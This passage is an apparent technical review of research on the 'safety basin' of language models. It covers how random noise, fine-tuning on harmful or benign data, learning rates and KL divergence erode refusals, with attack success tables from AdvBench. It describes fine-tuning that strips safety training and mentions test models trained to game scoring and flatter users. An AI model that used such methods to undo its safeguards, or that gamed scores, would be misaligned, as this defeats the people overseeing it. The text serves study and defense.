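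The VISAGE score can also change while the weights stay the same. Removing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's request, cut the score of an older Mistral model (7B-instruct-v0.1) from 74.11 to 20.78. LLaMA2's score fell by less than 5 points in the same test.

### Does the score predict what fine-tuning does?

Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE as a way to predict how badly fine-tuning will damage a model before anyone fine-tunes it. To check this, they fully fine-tuned LLaMA2 (VISAGE 85.32) and Vicuna (73.26) on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, passing through the examples five times. The attack success rates on all 520 AdvBench requests were as follows:

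| Harmful examples | LLaMA2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score was safer at every dose. But two models are too few to show that the score predicts safety after fine-tuning, because a score unrelated to fine-tuning would rank them correctly half the time. The ordinary attack success rate before fine-tuning ranks them correctly too. The doses were also too large. Ten examples removed most of the refusals in both models (90 and 95 percent attack success on the 80-request set), which left little room for a difference. The 4-point gap at ten examples is about twice the sampling error for 520 requests, and that error doesn't include variation between training runs. A convincing check would need a dozen or more models and doses small enough that some of the models keep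 refusing.

Vicuna-7B-v1.5's score also differs between tables. Its VISAGE is 73.26 in the table of fine-tuning results but 77.37, with its default prompt, in the table of system prompts. LLaMA2 has 85.32 in both. Vicuna is below LLaMA2 with either score, but the 4-point discrepancy is a third of the 12-point gap the comparison relies on.

Peng and colleagues also mixed 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones and trained for ten passes instead of five, which doubled the exposure to each harmful example. Attack success still stayed at or below 1.3 percent in both models. They explain that the safe data kept the models inside the basin. In a map of attack success on the plane through the original LLaMA2 and its two fine-tuned versions, the mixed-data model is in the safe region and the purely harmful one is outside it. These positions follow from the low and high attack success of the two models,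 because the safe region is simply the set of points where the model refuses. The safe examples taught refusal directly, and that is enough to explain why attack success stayed low.

The random-direction maps cannot show the path of training, because that path occupies very few dimensions and a random direction is almost perpendicular to all of them. The VISAGE paper instead projects the path onto the line between the original and the fine-tuned model. The basin that defines VISAGE and the path that leaves it therefore appear on different plots.

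### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared weight perturbations of equal length in several kinds of direction. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model on AdvBench and three ability tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

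Their noise has the same standard deviation, σ, for every weight, so the distance in a model with n weights is about σ√n. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7 billion weights, so σ = 0.003 corresponds to a distance of about 251. Converting this distance into Peng's α requires the lengths of the model's layers, so the widths in the two papers are not comparable without them.

Along random directions, all four scores stayed nearly level and then collapsed. The programming score of Qwen2.5-7B declined gradually before its collapse. It was 88 percent without noise, 80 percent at σ = 0.003, 74 percent at 0.004, 45 percent at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Its static width is 0.0025 with a margin of 5 points and about 0.0032 with a margin of 10 points.

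Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the worst direction, the one in which a perturbation of a given length raises the loss most. Along the direction they found, every score in every model fell to its minimum at the smallest distance tested.

They also tested three directions that fine-tuning takes, each scaled to the same length as the noise. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to an official further-trained version looked much like a random one. The direction from fine-tuning on Alpaca, the general instruction set, gave a narrower basin with steeper sides. The direction from ten steps of training on AdvBench destroyed refusals almost at once but left the other abilities intact. These plots follow a straight line from the original model, often far past the point where training stopped. They show how dangerous a direction is, but the path training takes may curve away from that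 line.

### "Over 90 percent of directions"

A handful of random directions might not represent a space with billions of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues use a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method for finding the lowest proportion compatible with a sample. They state with 99 percent confidence that, for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench at σ = 0.01, more than 90 percent of directions form a strict basin, in which the score does not drop at all.

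The method is sound and needs surprisingly few samples. If all k sampled directions pass, the lower limit p solves p^k = 0.005, because a 99 percent interval leaves half a percent on each side. With k = 51, p is just over 0.90, so 51 passes and no failures would support the claim. Their own sample size was 100,000. However, the result covers only directions drawn at random, and fine-tuning does not choose its directions that way. Even with a bound of 99.99 percent, every direction that training ever takes could be in the remaining 0.01 percent.

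The claimed noise level, σ = 0.01, is harder to accept. In the same paper's table of raw scores, the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B stays constant only up to σ = 0.001, and its programming ability is gone by 0.006. The main text uses σ = 0.003 for its theoretical example, but the appendix gives that value as 0.03. A misplaced decimal point would explain most of these discrepancies. Until someone confirms that, the claim is evidence that a basin exists in most random directions, but not that its width is 0.01.

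Both papers find wider basins in larger models. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in the LLaMA2 model with 13 billion weights than in the one with 7 billion. Chen and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5. The 0.5-billion model had hardly any basin, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's, measured in noise per weight. Total distance also grows with the square root of the number of weights, so by that measure the 32-billion model's basin is about four times as wide. The evidence comes from two model families, and the sizes within a family can differ in more than their number of weights.

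### Is the basin special to safety?

Peng and colleagues moved LLaMA2 along one random direction, tested it on three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy) and saw gradual changes without a cliff. Chen and colleagues found capability basins in three model families and on three kinds of test, and they attribute the difference to the metric. By their account, the earlier study scored capability by likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the right answer, whereas they scored the finished answers as right or wrong.

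Chen's evidence is much broader than the older result, which comes from one model and one direction. In the older result, LLaMA2's algebra score also peaked at α = 0.2, well away from the original weights. Random damage is unlikely to improve algebra, so it is more plausible that the score was mostly noise. Guessing earns 25 percent on four-option questions, and a model that starts near that level has little room to get worse.

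Chen's results also show wider basins for easier tests such as MMLU than for GPQA, a harder one. The width of a "capability basin" therefore depends partly on the questions researchers choose, and comparing the widths of the safety and mathematics basins is of little use unless the two tests are about equally hard for the model.

### Why pass-or-fail scores produce cliffs

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible token a score, and under greedy decoding it always picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the first token determines whether the answer refuses or complies, and let g be the refusal token's score minus the compliance token's score. The model then assigns refusing a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

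If g starts at 4 and falls by 1 with each unit of dose, the probability of refusal falls from 98 percent to 95, 88 and 73 over the first three units. Under greedy decoding, the model still refuses every time, so the pass-or-fail score doesn't change. At dose 4, g reaches 0, and just beyond that the model complies every time. If researchers instead sample tokens at random according to their probabilities, the refusal rate falls gradually, matching the probability of refusal at each dose. With a margin of 5 points, the same weights have a static width of 4 under greedy decoding and about 1.4 under random sampling.

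The average over many prompts drops sharply only if their leads run out at about the same dose. If some prompts start with g = 1 and others with g = 10, the average declines gradually. This may be one reason the programming score declined slowly before it dropped sharply. A program also needs many correct tokens to work, so different tasks can fail at very different doses.

Chen and colleagues confirm the main point, finding a smooth curve when they scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood. But they deny that the basin is only a thresholding effect. They added noise to the weights of nine copies of the model and, using greedy decoding, asked each for help with hacking a government database. All nine refused, one of them offering advice on cybersecurity instead. The wording of the answers differed, so the noise was large enough to change some choices of token. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence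 of "semantic stability", meaning that the basin contains many different texts with the same upshot. They suggest that training tends to settle in flat regions, and that large models have many equivalent solutions lying close together.

The experiment rules out the crudest version of the thresholding explanation, in which no token changes at all, but not the version in the example above. All the printed answers open with the same apology and the same "I can't assist", and differ only afterwards. A large lead for the top token at the first few positions and near-ties later would produce this pattern. The test also used a single prompt.

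Users see a model's answers rather than its likelihoods, so a sudden drop in the aligned rate matters in practice whatever causes it. But a pass-or-fail score gives no warning that the drop is near. Two copies of a model can both refuse every request even if refusal is much more likely than compliance in one and only slightly more likely in the other. Recording this margin at each dose, alongside the aligned rate, would distinguish the two copies with almost no extra work.

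### Width depends on direction

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how safe LLaMA2-7B remained as they moved its weights in two directions. The alignment direction is the difference between the safety-trained model's weights and its base model's. The harmful direction is the change in weights from fine-tuning on harmful examples. The model stayed safe over a long distance in the alignment direction but became unsafe after a short move in the harmful one. They call this a "narrow safety basin".

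They turned this into a defense by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss for any movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 samples, up to 20 percent of them harmful, the harmful score (the share of unsafe answers) averaged 21.5 percent. The penalty cut this to 4.1 percent and left accuracy on the intended task unchanged.

The defense works better than the explanation. Being almost perpendicular to the alignment direction cannot be what makes a direction dangerous. Yang and colleagues stress that the harmful direction is almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), but random directions are too, at about 0.0085 in their own table, and those do little harm. The random figure is also much larger than expected. A formula that Peng and colleagues cite gives about 0.00001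 for two random directions in 7 billion dimensions, so the small differences between these cosines are poor evidence of anything.

If the alignment direction is a single line in a space of billions of dimensions, nearly every update is perpendicular to it, and a penalty on perpendicular movement restrains almost all movement. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from keeping the model close to its starting weights. Lisa, a rival defense that also limits drift, averaged 14.5 percent in its better version, so closeness may not explain the whole benefit. But Lisa differs in other ways, and a more direct test would use a penalty of equal strength on distance in any direction.

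A basin's width depends on the direction in which the weights move, which in turn depends on the training data. Chen and colleagues computed the directions in which training on insecure code and on secure code would push the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. MMLU scores held up for about the same distance in both directions, but refusals failed much sooner in the insecure direction than in the secure one. A model can thus leave the safety basin while still well inside the basin for general ability.

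### Why training does not stay out of the sensitive directions

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain why harmless fine-tuning can affect the directions that refusal depends on, even if there are only a few out of billions. They first work out the argument that fine-tuning should miss so few directions, then show why it fails.

For small changes Δ in the weights, the loss of alignment is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's answers respond to small moves in each direction. For a random move of length η, the average loss is η² × Tr(F) / 2n, where Tr(F) is the sum of the sensitivities in all n directions. In the extreme case where a single direction has all the sensitivity, a random move does on average 1/n as much damage as a move of the same length along that direction. It has to be √n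 times as long to do the same damage, or about 84,000 times as long for a model with 7 billion weights. Basins therefore look wide in random directions because only a small part of each move lies along the sensitive directions.

Training is not random, and it can turn toward the sensitive direction even if it starts out perpendicular to it. A model with two weights shows how. Let x and y both start at 0, let refusal depend on y alone, with a loss of ½λy², and let the fine-tuning loss be

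L = −x − cxy

At the start, the gradient has no y component, so the first step does not affect refusal. But y then grows at the rate cx. Since x is roughly equal to the training time t, y ≈ ct²/2, and the loss of refusal is λc²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore makes the loss of refusal 16 times larger. A defense that checks only the first step would not detect it.

Springer and colleagues prove that the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training if three conditions hold: alignment is concentrated in a few sensitive directions, fine-tuning starts nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path toward them. They conclude that the collapse is structurally inevitable, but this follows only when all three conditions hold. Their experiments do not test the growth law or measure the bending, which they consider too computationally demanding.

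Their measurements are still useful. Using 100 safe answers, they estimated F for small Qwen and LLaMA models and confirmed that a few directions dominate. They then fine-tuned the models on seven data sets and calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the change in weights. This score is in effect a distance that counts movement in sensitive directions more heavily. After full fine-tuning, it separated the data sets that damaged safety from those that did little harm, with one exception. After LoRA training, it showed no clear relationship to damage. Not every run did damage. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics.

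### Pre-training length

Sensitivity may also depend on the length of pre-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) links very long pre-training to lower tolerance of random noise in the weights, and argues that this makes the models harder to fine-tune, an effect called catastrophic overtraining. If that is right, two models of the same size can have different basin widths because one was trained on more text.

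Chen and colleagues call their work complementary to this, but their own observation suggests the opposite. They pre-trained a 127-million-weight model on eight times the text that a common rule recommends for its size, and the basin widened steadily as training went on. They suggest that overtraining might make models more robust. Results from a model this small are weak evidence of how a much larger one behaves after far longer training, and the basin could widen at first and narrow later. Comparisons between models therefore shouldn't assume either trend, and it is safer to measure several checkpoints from one pre-training run.

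### What random-direction width says about real training

Another experiment with the same small model supports its relevance. Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights at every step of pre-training, which widened the basin, and then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca. The wider basin was associated with less forgetting, as the loss on the original text rose by 0.40 (from 2.97 to 3.37), compared with 0.55 (from 2.94 to 3.49) after ordinary pre-training.

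They claim a strict correspondence between tolerance of noise and resistance to fine-tuning, but their own figures contradict it. A model pre-trained with mild dropout (random noise in the internal signals) withstood the strongest noise much better than the ordinary model, with a loss of 4.97 against 7.41. Yet at the largest fine-tuning distance it had forgotten more than the ordinary model on all four data sets, with a loss of 12.94 against 7.41 on Alpaca. Fine-tuning also did at least as much damage as random noise that moved the weights a hundred times as far.

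Distances measured from Qwen2.5-7B make the same point at full size.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise, σ = 0.003 | 251 |
| To an official further-trained version | 152 |
| Back to the base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 |

Chen and colleagues treat 251 as the size of the basin and observe that all these fine-tuned models lie within it. For harmless fine-tuning, they take this as confirmation that staying inside the basin preserves a model's abilities. But the AdvBench run, which moved the weights in the direction that destroys refusals, moved them about 3,500 times less than the noise did. The base model, which has not yet been trained to refuse, is only a tenth of the radius away. The sphere of radius 251 around this model contains many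 models that do not refuse, but random noise almost never produces one.

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that *any* change of a given length can do. It applies to a model that runs with noise added to its weights. If that model scores p before fine-tuning, then after a move of length D it scores at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a loss of more than 5 points is impossible only up to D ≈ 0.0007. Even the AdvBench run moved about a hundred times as far. The guarantee is valid and far too weak to cover any of the fine-tuning in the table.

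A width measured with random noise describes a model's tolerance of undirected errors, such as those from rounding the weights to save memory. It is a weak indicator of the model's tolerance of harmless fine-tuning and gives no usable limit for harmful fine-tuning.

Random noise is more valuable as a control. For each fine-tuned copy, researchers can make a second copy by adding noise to the original weights, matching the length of the fine-tuning change in every layer. If the fine-tuned copy complies with harmful requests and the noisy one still refuses, the direction of the change caused the damage, since both copies are the same distance from the original. If both comply, distance alone might explain the result. The check requires one more round of tests but no training.

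## Measuring the perturbation in training steps and examples

Researchers who fine-tune a model usually measure the dose in training steps or examples. Both are easy to count, and within a run a later checkpoint has always had more training than an earlier one. But the same number of steps or examples can change the model by very different amounts in different runs.

### What one step does to the weights

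Most fine-tuning uses Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales the gradient for each weight. Under Adam, a weight moves by roughly the learning rate η (the step size) at each step, whether its gradient is large or small. The sum of the learning rates over a run is therefore a rough limit on how far a weight can travel. Take two invented runs of 40 steps:

- Run A keeps the learning rate at 0.0001, so the limit is 40 × 0.0001 = 0.004.
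- Run B starts at 0.00001 and falls steadily to zero. Its average rate is half the starting rate, so the limit is 40 × 0.000005 = 0.0002.

Run A can move each weight 20 times as far as run B. How far a weight actually moves within its limit depends on whether its steps go in the same direction. Forty steps of size η in the same direction move it 40η, but forty in random directions typically leave it only about 6η from its start (the square root of 40 is 6.3).

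The learning rate schedule also affects comparisons made partway through a run. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests a defense against emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Most of its runs start at a learning rate of 0.000075, which decays to zero over one pass through the data. Its longer runs use a constant 0.0000375, so that the learning rate summed over the first pass is about the same. Halfway through that pass, however, the decaying run has used 75 percent of its total and the constant run only 50 percent.

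The number of training examples is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size, which is the number of examples in each step. A set of 6,000 examples takes 3,000 steps in batches of 2 but only 47 in batches of 128. Rao and colleagues give a batch size of 2 for their financial-advice experiments, but they count 40 examples in 5 steps, and each phase on 6,000 examples took about 700 steps. Both figures imply about 8 examples per step, perhaps because the software combined several small batches before each update. Calculating the dose from the stated batch size would therefore give a result that is wrong by a factor of about four.

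LoRA adds two more settings. The matrix it adds to the model is (α/r)BA, where A and B are the thin matrices, r is the rank (the number of columns in B) and α is a scaling factor unrelated to the α of the noise experiments. B starts at zero, and Adam's first step moves each of its entries by about η. The r resulting pieces are nearly perpendicular, so their combined length grows with √r, and the change in the matrix is proportional to αη/√r. Rao and colleagues used two setups:

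| Setup | α | η | αη/√r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, single adapter | 256 | 0.00002 | 0.0051 |
| Rank 32, all target matrices | 64 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |

The first step changes a matrix about 45 times as much in the rank-1 setup as in the rank-32 setup. The rank-32 setup changes many more matrices, which offsets part of the difference in total distance. Some software divides α by √r instead of r, which would make the ratio 8.

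Rounding can cancel a training step's change to a weight. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in training, values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of 0.02 that should move by 0.00001 stays where it is unless the software keeps a more precise copy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that this effect explained why reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's own good answers) seemed to change only a few weights. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the pattern disappeared and performance stayed the same.

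Counting distinct examples instead of training steps leaves out repetition. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes several deliberately misaligned test models. Those that exploit flaws in scoring were trained on about 1,000 examples five times each, and those that flatter the user were trained on about 20 examples ten times each, at the same learning rate. The first group had about 50 times as many distinct examples, but only about 25 times as many counting repeats.

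Fine-tuning on more examples can do less harm. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) selects harmless examples that are unusually damaging to safety when used for fine-tuning. Harmfulness after fine-tuning peaked at 50 to 100 of these examples and then declined, possibly because larger selections contained more examples that don't affect safety. Harmfulness was also highest at batch sizes between 10 and 20.

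Changing only the learning rate can change how much damage a data set does. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that GPT-4o, fine-tuned on insecure code, scored 2.38 points lower on a 10-point alignment scale than a copy fine-tuned on secure code. With the learning rate cut to 3 percent of the default, the gap was 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the coding task. That result comes from a single reduced rate.

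### Testing at successive checkpoints

The same paper has the most detailed time courses. It covers 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, each trained with LoRA on 5,400 coding examples in batches of 128, which took about 40 steps. Copies trained on secure code served as controls. At each checkpoint, the model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge scored the completions. Seven combinations of model and seed became significantly misaligned. The table gives the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference from the control, both on this test and on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods.

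| Model | Seed | Last safe step, alignment | Coding task learned by then | Last safe step, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% | no significant loss |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% | no significant loss |
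| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87% | 32 |

Alignment fell sharply after step 8 in the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run. In most runs, the model had learned nearly all of the coding task before it became misaligned. But this depends on the training data. When the experiment was repeated with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average when they had made only 39 percent of their progress on the medical task. The alignment test includes questions about safety and harm, which are much closer to medical advice than to code.

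The seed had a large effect. Qwen3-235B stayed safe twice as long with one seed as with the other, and three models became significantly misaligned with only one of their two seeds. The choice of test mattered even more. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200 lasted 36 steps on the alignment test but only 3 on the truthfulness test. Researchers have found the same sensitivity in safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning, which may look durable under one seed or learning rate and fail under another.

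A nonsignificant difference can still be larger than an acceptable margin, so these steps are not static widths. The procedure also works backward from the end of training and stops at the first checkpoint without a significant difference, so one nonsignificant result that occurs by chance late in a run makes the model look safe for longer. The step numbers are slightly uncertain because the paper describes checkpoints every 5 steps, but most of the steps in its table are multiples of 4.

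### Did anything jump?

Behavior can change suddenly while the weights change smoothly, and vice versa. Rao and colleagues looked for a sharp internal transition that Turner and colleagues (2025) had reported in a small LoRA setup. At each step, they compared the movement of the LoRA weights over the previous five steps with the movement over the next five to measure how sharply their path was turning. The path turned abruptly near step 200 of the first round of training on risky advice, and the gradient spiked around the same time. Neither event coincided with a rise in misaligned answers, and the abrupt turn did not recur in later phases.

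This is evidence against using such a turn as a warning sign, but it has two weaknesses. Rao and colleagues tested behavior only every 25 steps, so they could not have located a behavioral jump more precisely than that. They also compared the turn in the rank-1 setup with misalignment rates from the rank-32 setup.

Work on order parameters, single numbers that track a system through a transition, suggests that different behaviors shift at different times. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that changes in alignment made up only about 3 percent of the total change in behavior, and that alignment deteriorated last, after style and persona had changed.

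Loss showed no comparable jump. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared loss on the narrow training task with alignment on unrelated questions. In most cases, each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower loss and better alignment than the other. The largest advantage they found shrank as they tested on more questions, as it would if it were mostly noise.

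Loss may therefore be a better measure of dose than steps for comparing schedules on one data set. It doesn't work for comparisons across data sets, because their losses are on different scales. In some of Zhang's runs, loss also fell quickly and then leveled off, so it can't be used to tell the late checkpoints apart.

Measurements over time also need to continue past the planned end of training. *BLOCK-EM*'s defense worked for the usual single pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned with further passes.

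### Equal steps, unequal damage

Two training runs with identical settings can do different amounts of damage if they use different examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, using Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. For each example, they calculated the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly training on that example would change the original model's weights. They trained separate copies of the model on 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with gradients near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. Every copy went through its examples three times at the same learning rate.

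They define alignment drift as lost VISAGE, the drop in the average safety margin under random noise.

| Model | Examples | VISAGE lost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (78.5 before training) | Large gradients | 29.7 | 18.4% |
| | Random | 21.5 | 12.7% |
| | Moderate gradients | 13.0 | 5.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (67.7 before training) | Large gradients | 18.8 | 15.1% |
| | Random | 14.9 | 9.8% |
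| | Moderate gradients | 8.4 | 4.9% |

In both models, the examples with large gradients caused more than twice as much drift as the moderate ones. Counting tokens would make the mismatch between dose and drift worse. In a separate audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the large-gradient group and 54.6 in the moderate group. If the training sets were similar to these groups, the set that caused more drift had about a fifth as many answer tokens.

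Bach and colleagues propose that examples with large gradients undo alignment training and pull the model back toward its pre-trained behavior. But many of these examples are classification and short factual questions, whose terse answers differ from the model's wordy style, so training on them might weaken refusals because of format alone. Comparing examples with large and moderate gradients, with answers of equal length, would distinguish the two explanations.

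A drop in VISAGE can also reflect two different changes, a narrower basin or a lower safety margin within it. A model that already complies with more requests before any noise is added has a lower margin throughout its basin, even if the basin is as wide as before. In Qwen2.5-7B, the large-gradient examples raised the attack success rate by 16.3 points, from 2.1 to 18.4, which alone could account for around half of the 29.7 VISAGE points lost. Bach and colleagues also set the noise range separately for each model, so different models' scores are not on a common scale.

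### One large step or many small ones

Bach and colleagues argue that one large step can carry a model out of the safety basin while many small ones might keep it inside, but they do not test this directly. Whether a model is inside a static basin depends only on its weights, and a hundred small steps in one direction lead to the same place as one step a hundred times as long. Small steps help if they partly cancel, or if the gradient, recalculated after each one, turns the path back. The recalculated gradient can also turn the path toward the directions that refusal depends on, as in the two-weight example of Springer and colleagues.

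The closest evidence is a test of gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set limit. Bach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks in a row and averaged the success rate of attacks on the model over the four stages. The average was 36.7 percent with standard training, which set the limit at 1.0. It was 31.2 percent with a limit of 0.5 and 32.4 percent with a limit of 0.1. Training only on examples with moderate gradients lowered it to 10.2 percent. Training on a random selection of examples gave 31.1 percent, so having fewer examples explains little of the drop to 10.2 percent.

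They conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the gradients. The selection results support this, but the clipping results add little support. They trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients. If clipping shrinks most gradients by a similar factor, AdamW largely reverses the change and the steps stay about as long as before. A direct test would compare one step at a learning rate of 0.001 with 100 steps at 0.00001 on the same examples, recording the distance traveled and the refusal rate for both.

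### KL divergence as a common unit

Steps, examples and losses describe the training, but a unit that works across methods has to describe the change in the model itself. A benchmark score is too coarse for this. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), a LLaMA2 chat model's accuracy fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 percent after fine-tuning, yet the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2 percent of the questions.

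KL divergence measures how far the changed model's probabilities have moved from the original's:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y) / p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to token y, and p(y) is the probability that the changed model gives to it. Researchers have the original model answer a fixed set of prompts, run both models over those answers, and average the formula's value over all the tokens. The average is zero if the two models agree exactly.

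In the earlier example of greedy decoding, the probability of refusing fell from 98 percent to 88 and then 73, but the model still refused every time. The KL divergence at those two points is 0.07 and 0.24, so it reflects a change that the pass-or-fail score does not show. It also depends on the order of the two models, and swapping p and p₀ raises the second value to 0.49.

For small weight changes, KL is about half of Springer and colleagues' overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, if both are calculated on the same prompts. Unlike raw weight distance, KL therefore doesn't increase with weight changes that have no effect on the answers.

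It is harder to decide which prompts to measure KL on. On ordinary prompts, a model that has only become terse can show a large KL even though it refuses as before. KL on harmful requests is more closely related to the disposition, but it partly measures the same thing as the refusal rate, so a strong relation between the two would be expected. Researchers can calculate KL on both sets, using the value on ordinary or training prompts as the dose and the value on harmful requests as an early sign of lost refusals.

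### Does KL predict damage better than weight distance?

The strongest evidence for KL comes from a small image experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL on the digit task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Three measures of weight change, which did not include plain weight distance, explained between 34 and 58 percent.

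They also intervened on KL directly. Many labelings are correct in this task, since any even label is correct for an even digit, and they worked out which correct labeling kept the network closest to its original outputs. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than any other method they tried, which is better evidence that KL itself matters than a correlation would be.

The relation was weaker in language models. KL explained 71 percent of the variation for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The published comparison of KL with weight measures covers only the image network.

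Later results are mixed. *GFT* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on given answers, moves a small mathematics model further in KL and causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning does. But *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that KL rose with forgetting on one data set, while on another, models with a larger KL often lost less of their ability to follow instructions. Each of these correlations comes from only six training runs.

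Weight-based measures predict forgetting better when they account for the direction of the update. *MixSD* (2026) scores how far an update points along the original model's sensitive directions. In three sizes of model, the score correlated with forgetting at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57, which means it explained 31, 67 and 32 percent of the variation. It predicted forgetting much better than the length of the update did.

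Nearly all of this concerns lost abilities, but the study by Bach and colleagues offers a limited check for refusals. Within each model, KL from the aligned original ranks the three sets of examples in the same order as attack success does, but this agreement does not hold across models. After training on examples with moderate gradients, Qwen2.5-7B had a KL of 0.17 and an attack success rate of 5.8 percent. LLaMA-3.1-8B, trained on examples with large gradients, had a lower KL of 0.14 but a higher attack success rate of 15.1 percent. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

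Penalizing KL during the four-task training did little for safety either. Attack success fell from 36.7 to 33.5 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and rose slightly in Qwen3-4B. A stronger penalty, or one applied to harmful requests, might have worked better. The evidence suggests that KL measures general change better than raw weight distance does, but it doesn't support using KL in place of testing the disposition.

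### What to report

No single unit is reliable enough, and recording several takes little effort. At every tested checkpoint, researchers should report the number of steps, examples and trained tokens, the sum of the learning rates so far, the weight distance and the KL divergence. For each run, they should also report the optimizer, peak learning rate, schedule, number format, number of passes over the data and true number of examples per step, along with LoRA's rank, α and scaling convention.

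Weight distance is easiest to compare as a fraction of the original weight vector's length. *RAFT* (2026) reports an average of 0.052 for ordinary fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.046 for its own method, and notes that weight distance is not the only factor in forgetting. For LoRA, the distance must be computed from the combined matrix (α/r)BA, because different pairs of A and B can produce the same weight change.

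The zero-dose control needs the same measurements. It trains for the same number of steps as the perturbed copies but may not move as far, since an aligned model usually assigns higher probability to correct answers than to harmful ones. If a perturbed copy has moved three times as far as the control, some of its extra damage may come from the distance moved rather than the harmful content.

Researchers can also check which unit suits their experiment. They fine-tune copies on the same data with two or three learning rates and batch sizes, test each run at several checkpoints, and plot the aligned rate against steps, weight distance and KL. The best unit brings the runs closest to a single curve. If a model fails at step 10 in one run and step 60 in another but at nearly the same KL in both, a basin width measured in KL will carry over to new settings better than one measured in steps.

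## Measuring the perturbation as the share of harmful training data

A dose can also be the share of harmful answers in a training set of fixed size, which keeps the amount of training the same at every dose. With N questions and a harmful share s, a copy trains on sN harmful answers and (1 − s)N correct ones.

Kaplan's October 2026 study follows this design. For example, he trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on 25 percent harmful data and another on 75 percent, and the two datasets differed only in the answers to half of the 6,000 medical questions.

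### What a share leaves open

Raising the share both adds harmful answers and removes correct ones. If a copy holds at 25 percent, either 1,500 harmful answers were too few to change it or the 4,500 correct ones counteracted them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models trained only on misaligned financial, medical or sports advice with models also trained on chat data about unrelated subjects. The chat data lowered the harmful share without removing any harmful examples, and misalignment fell only slightly. Adding unrelated data may therefore reduce misalignment much less than replacing harmful answers with correct ones.

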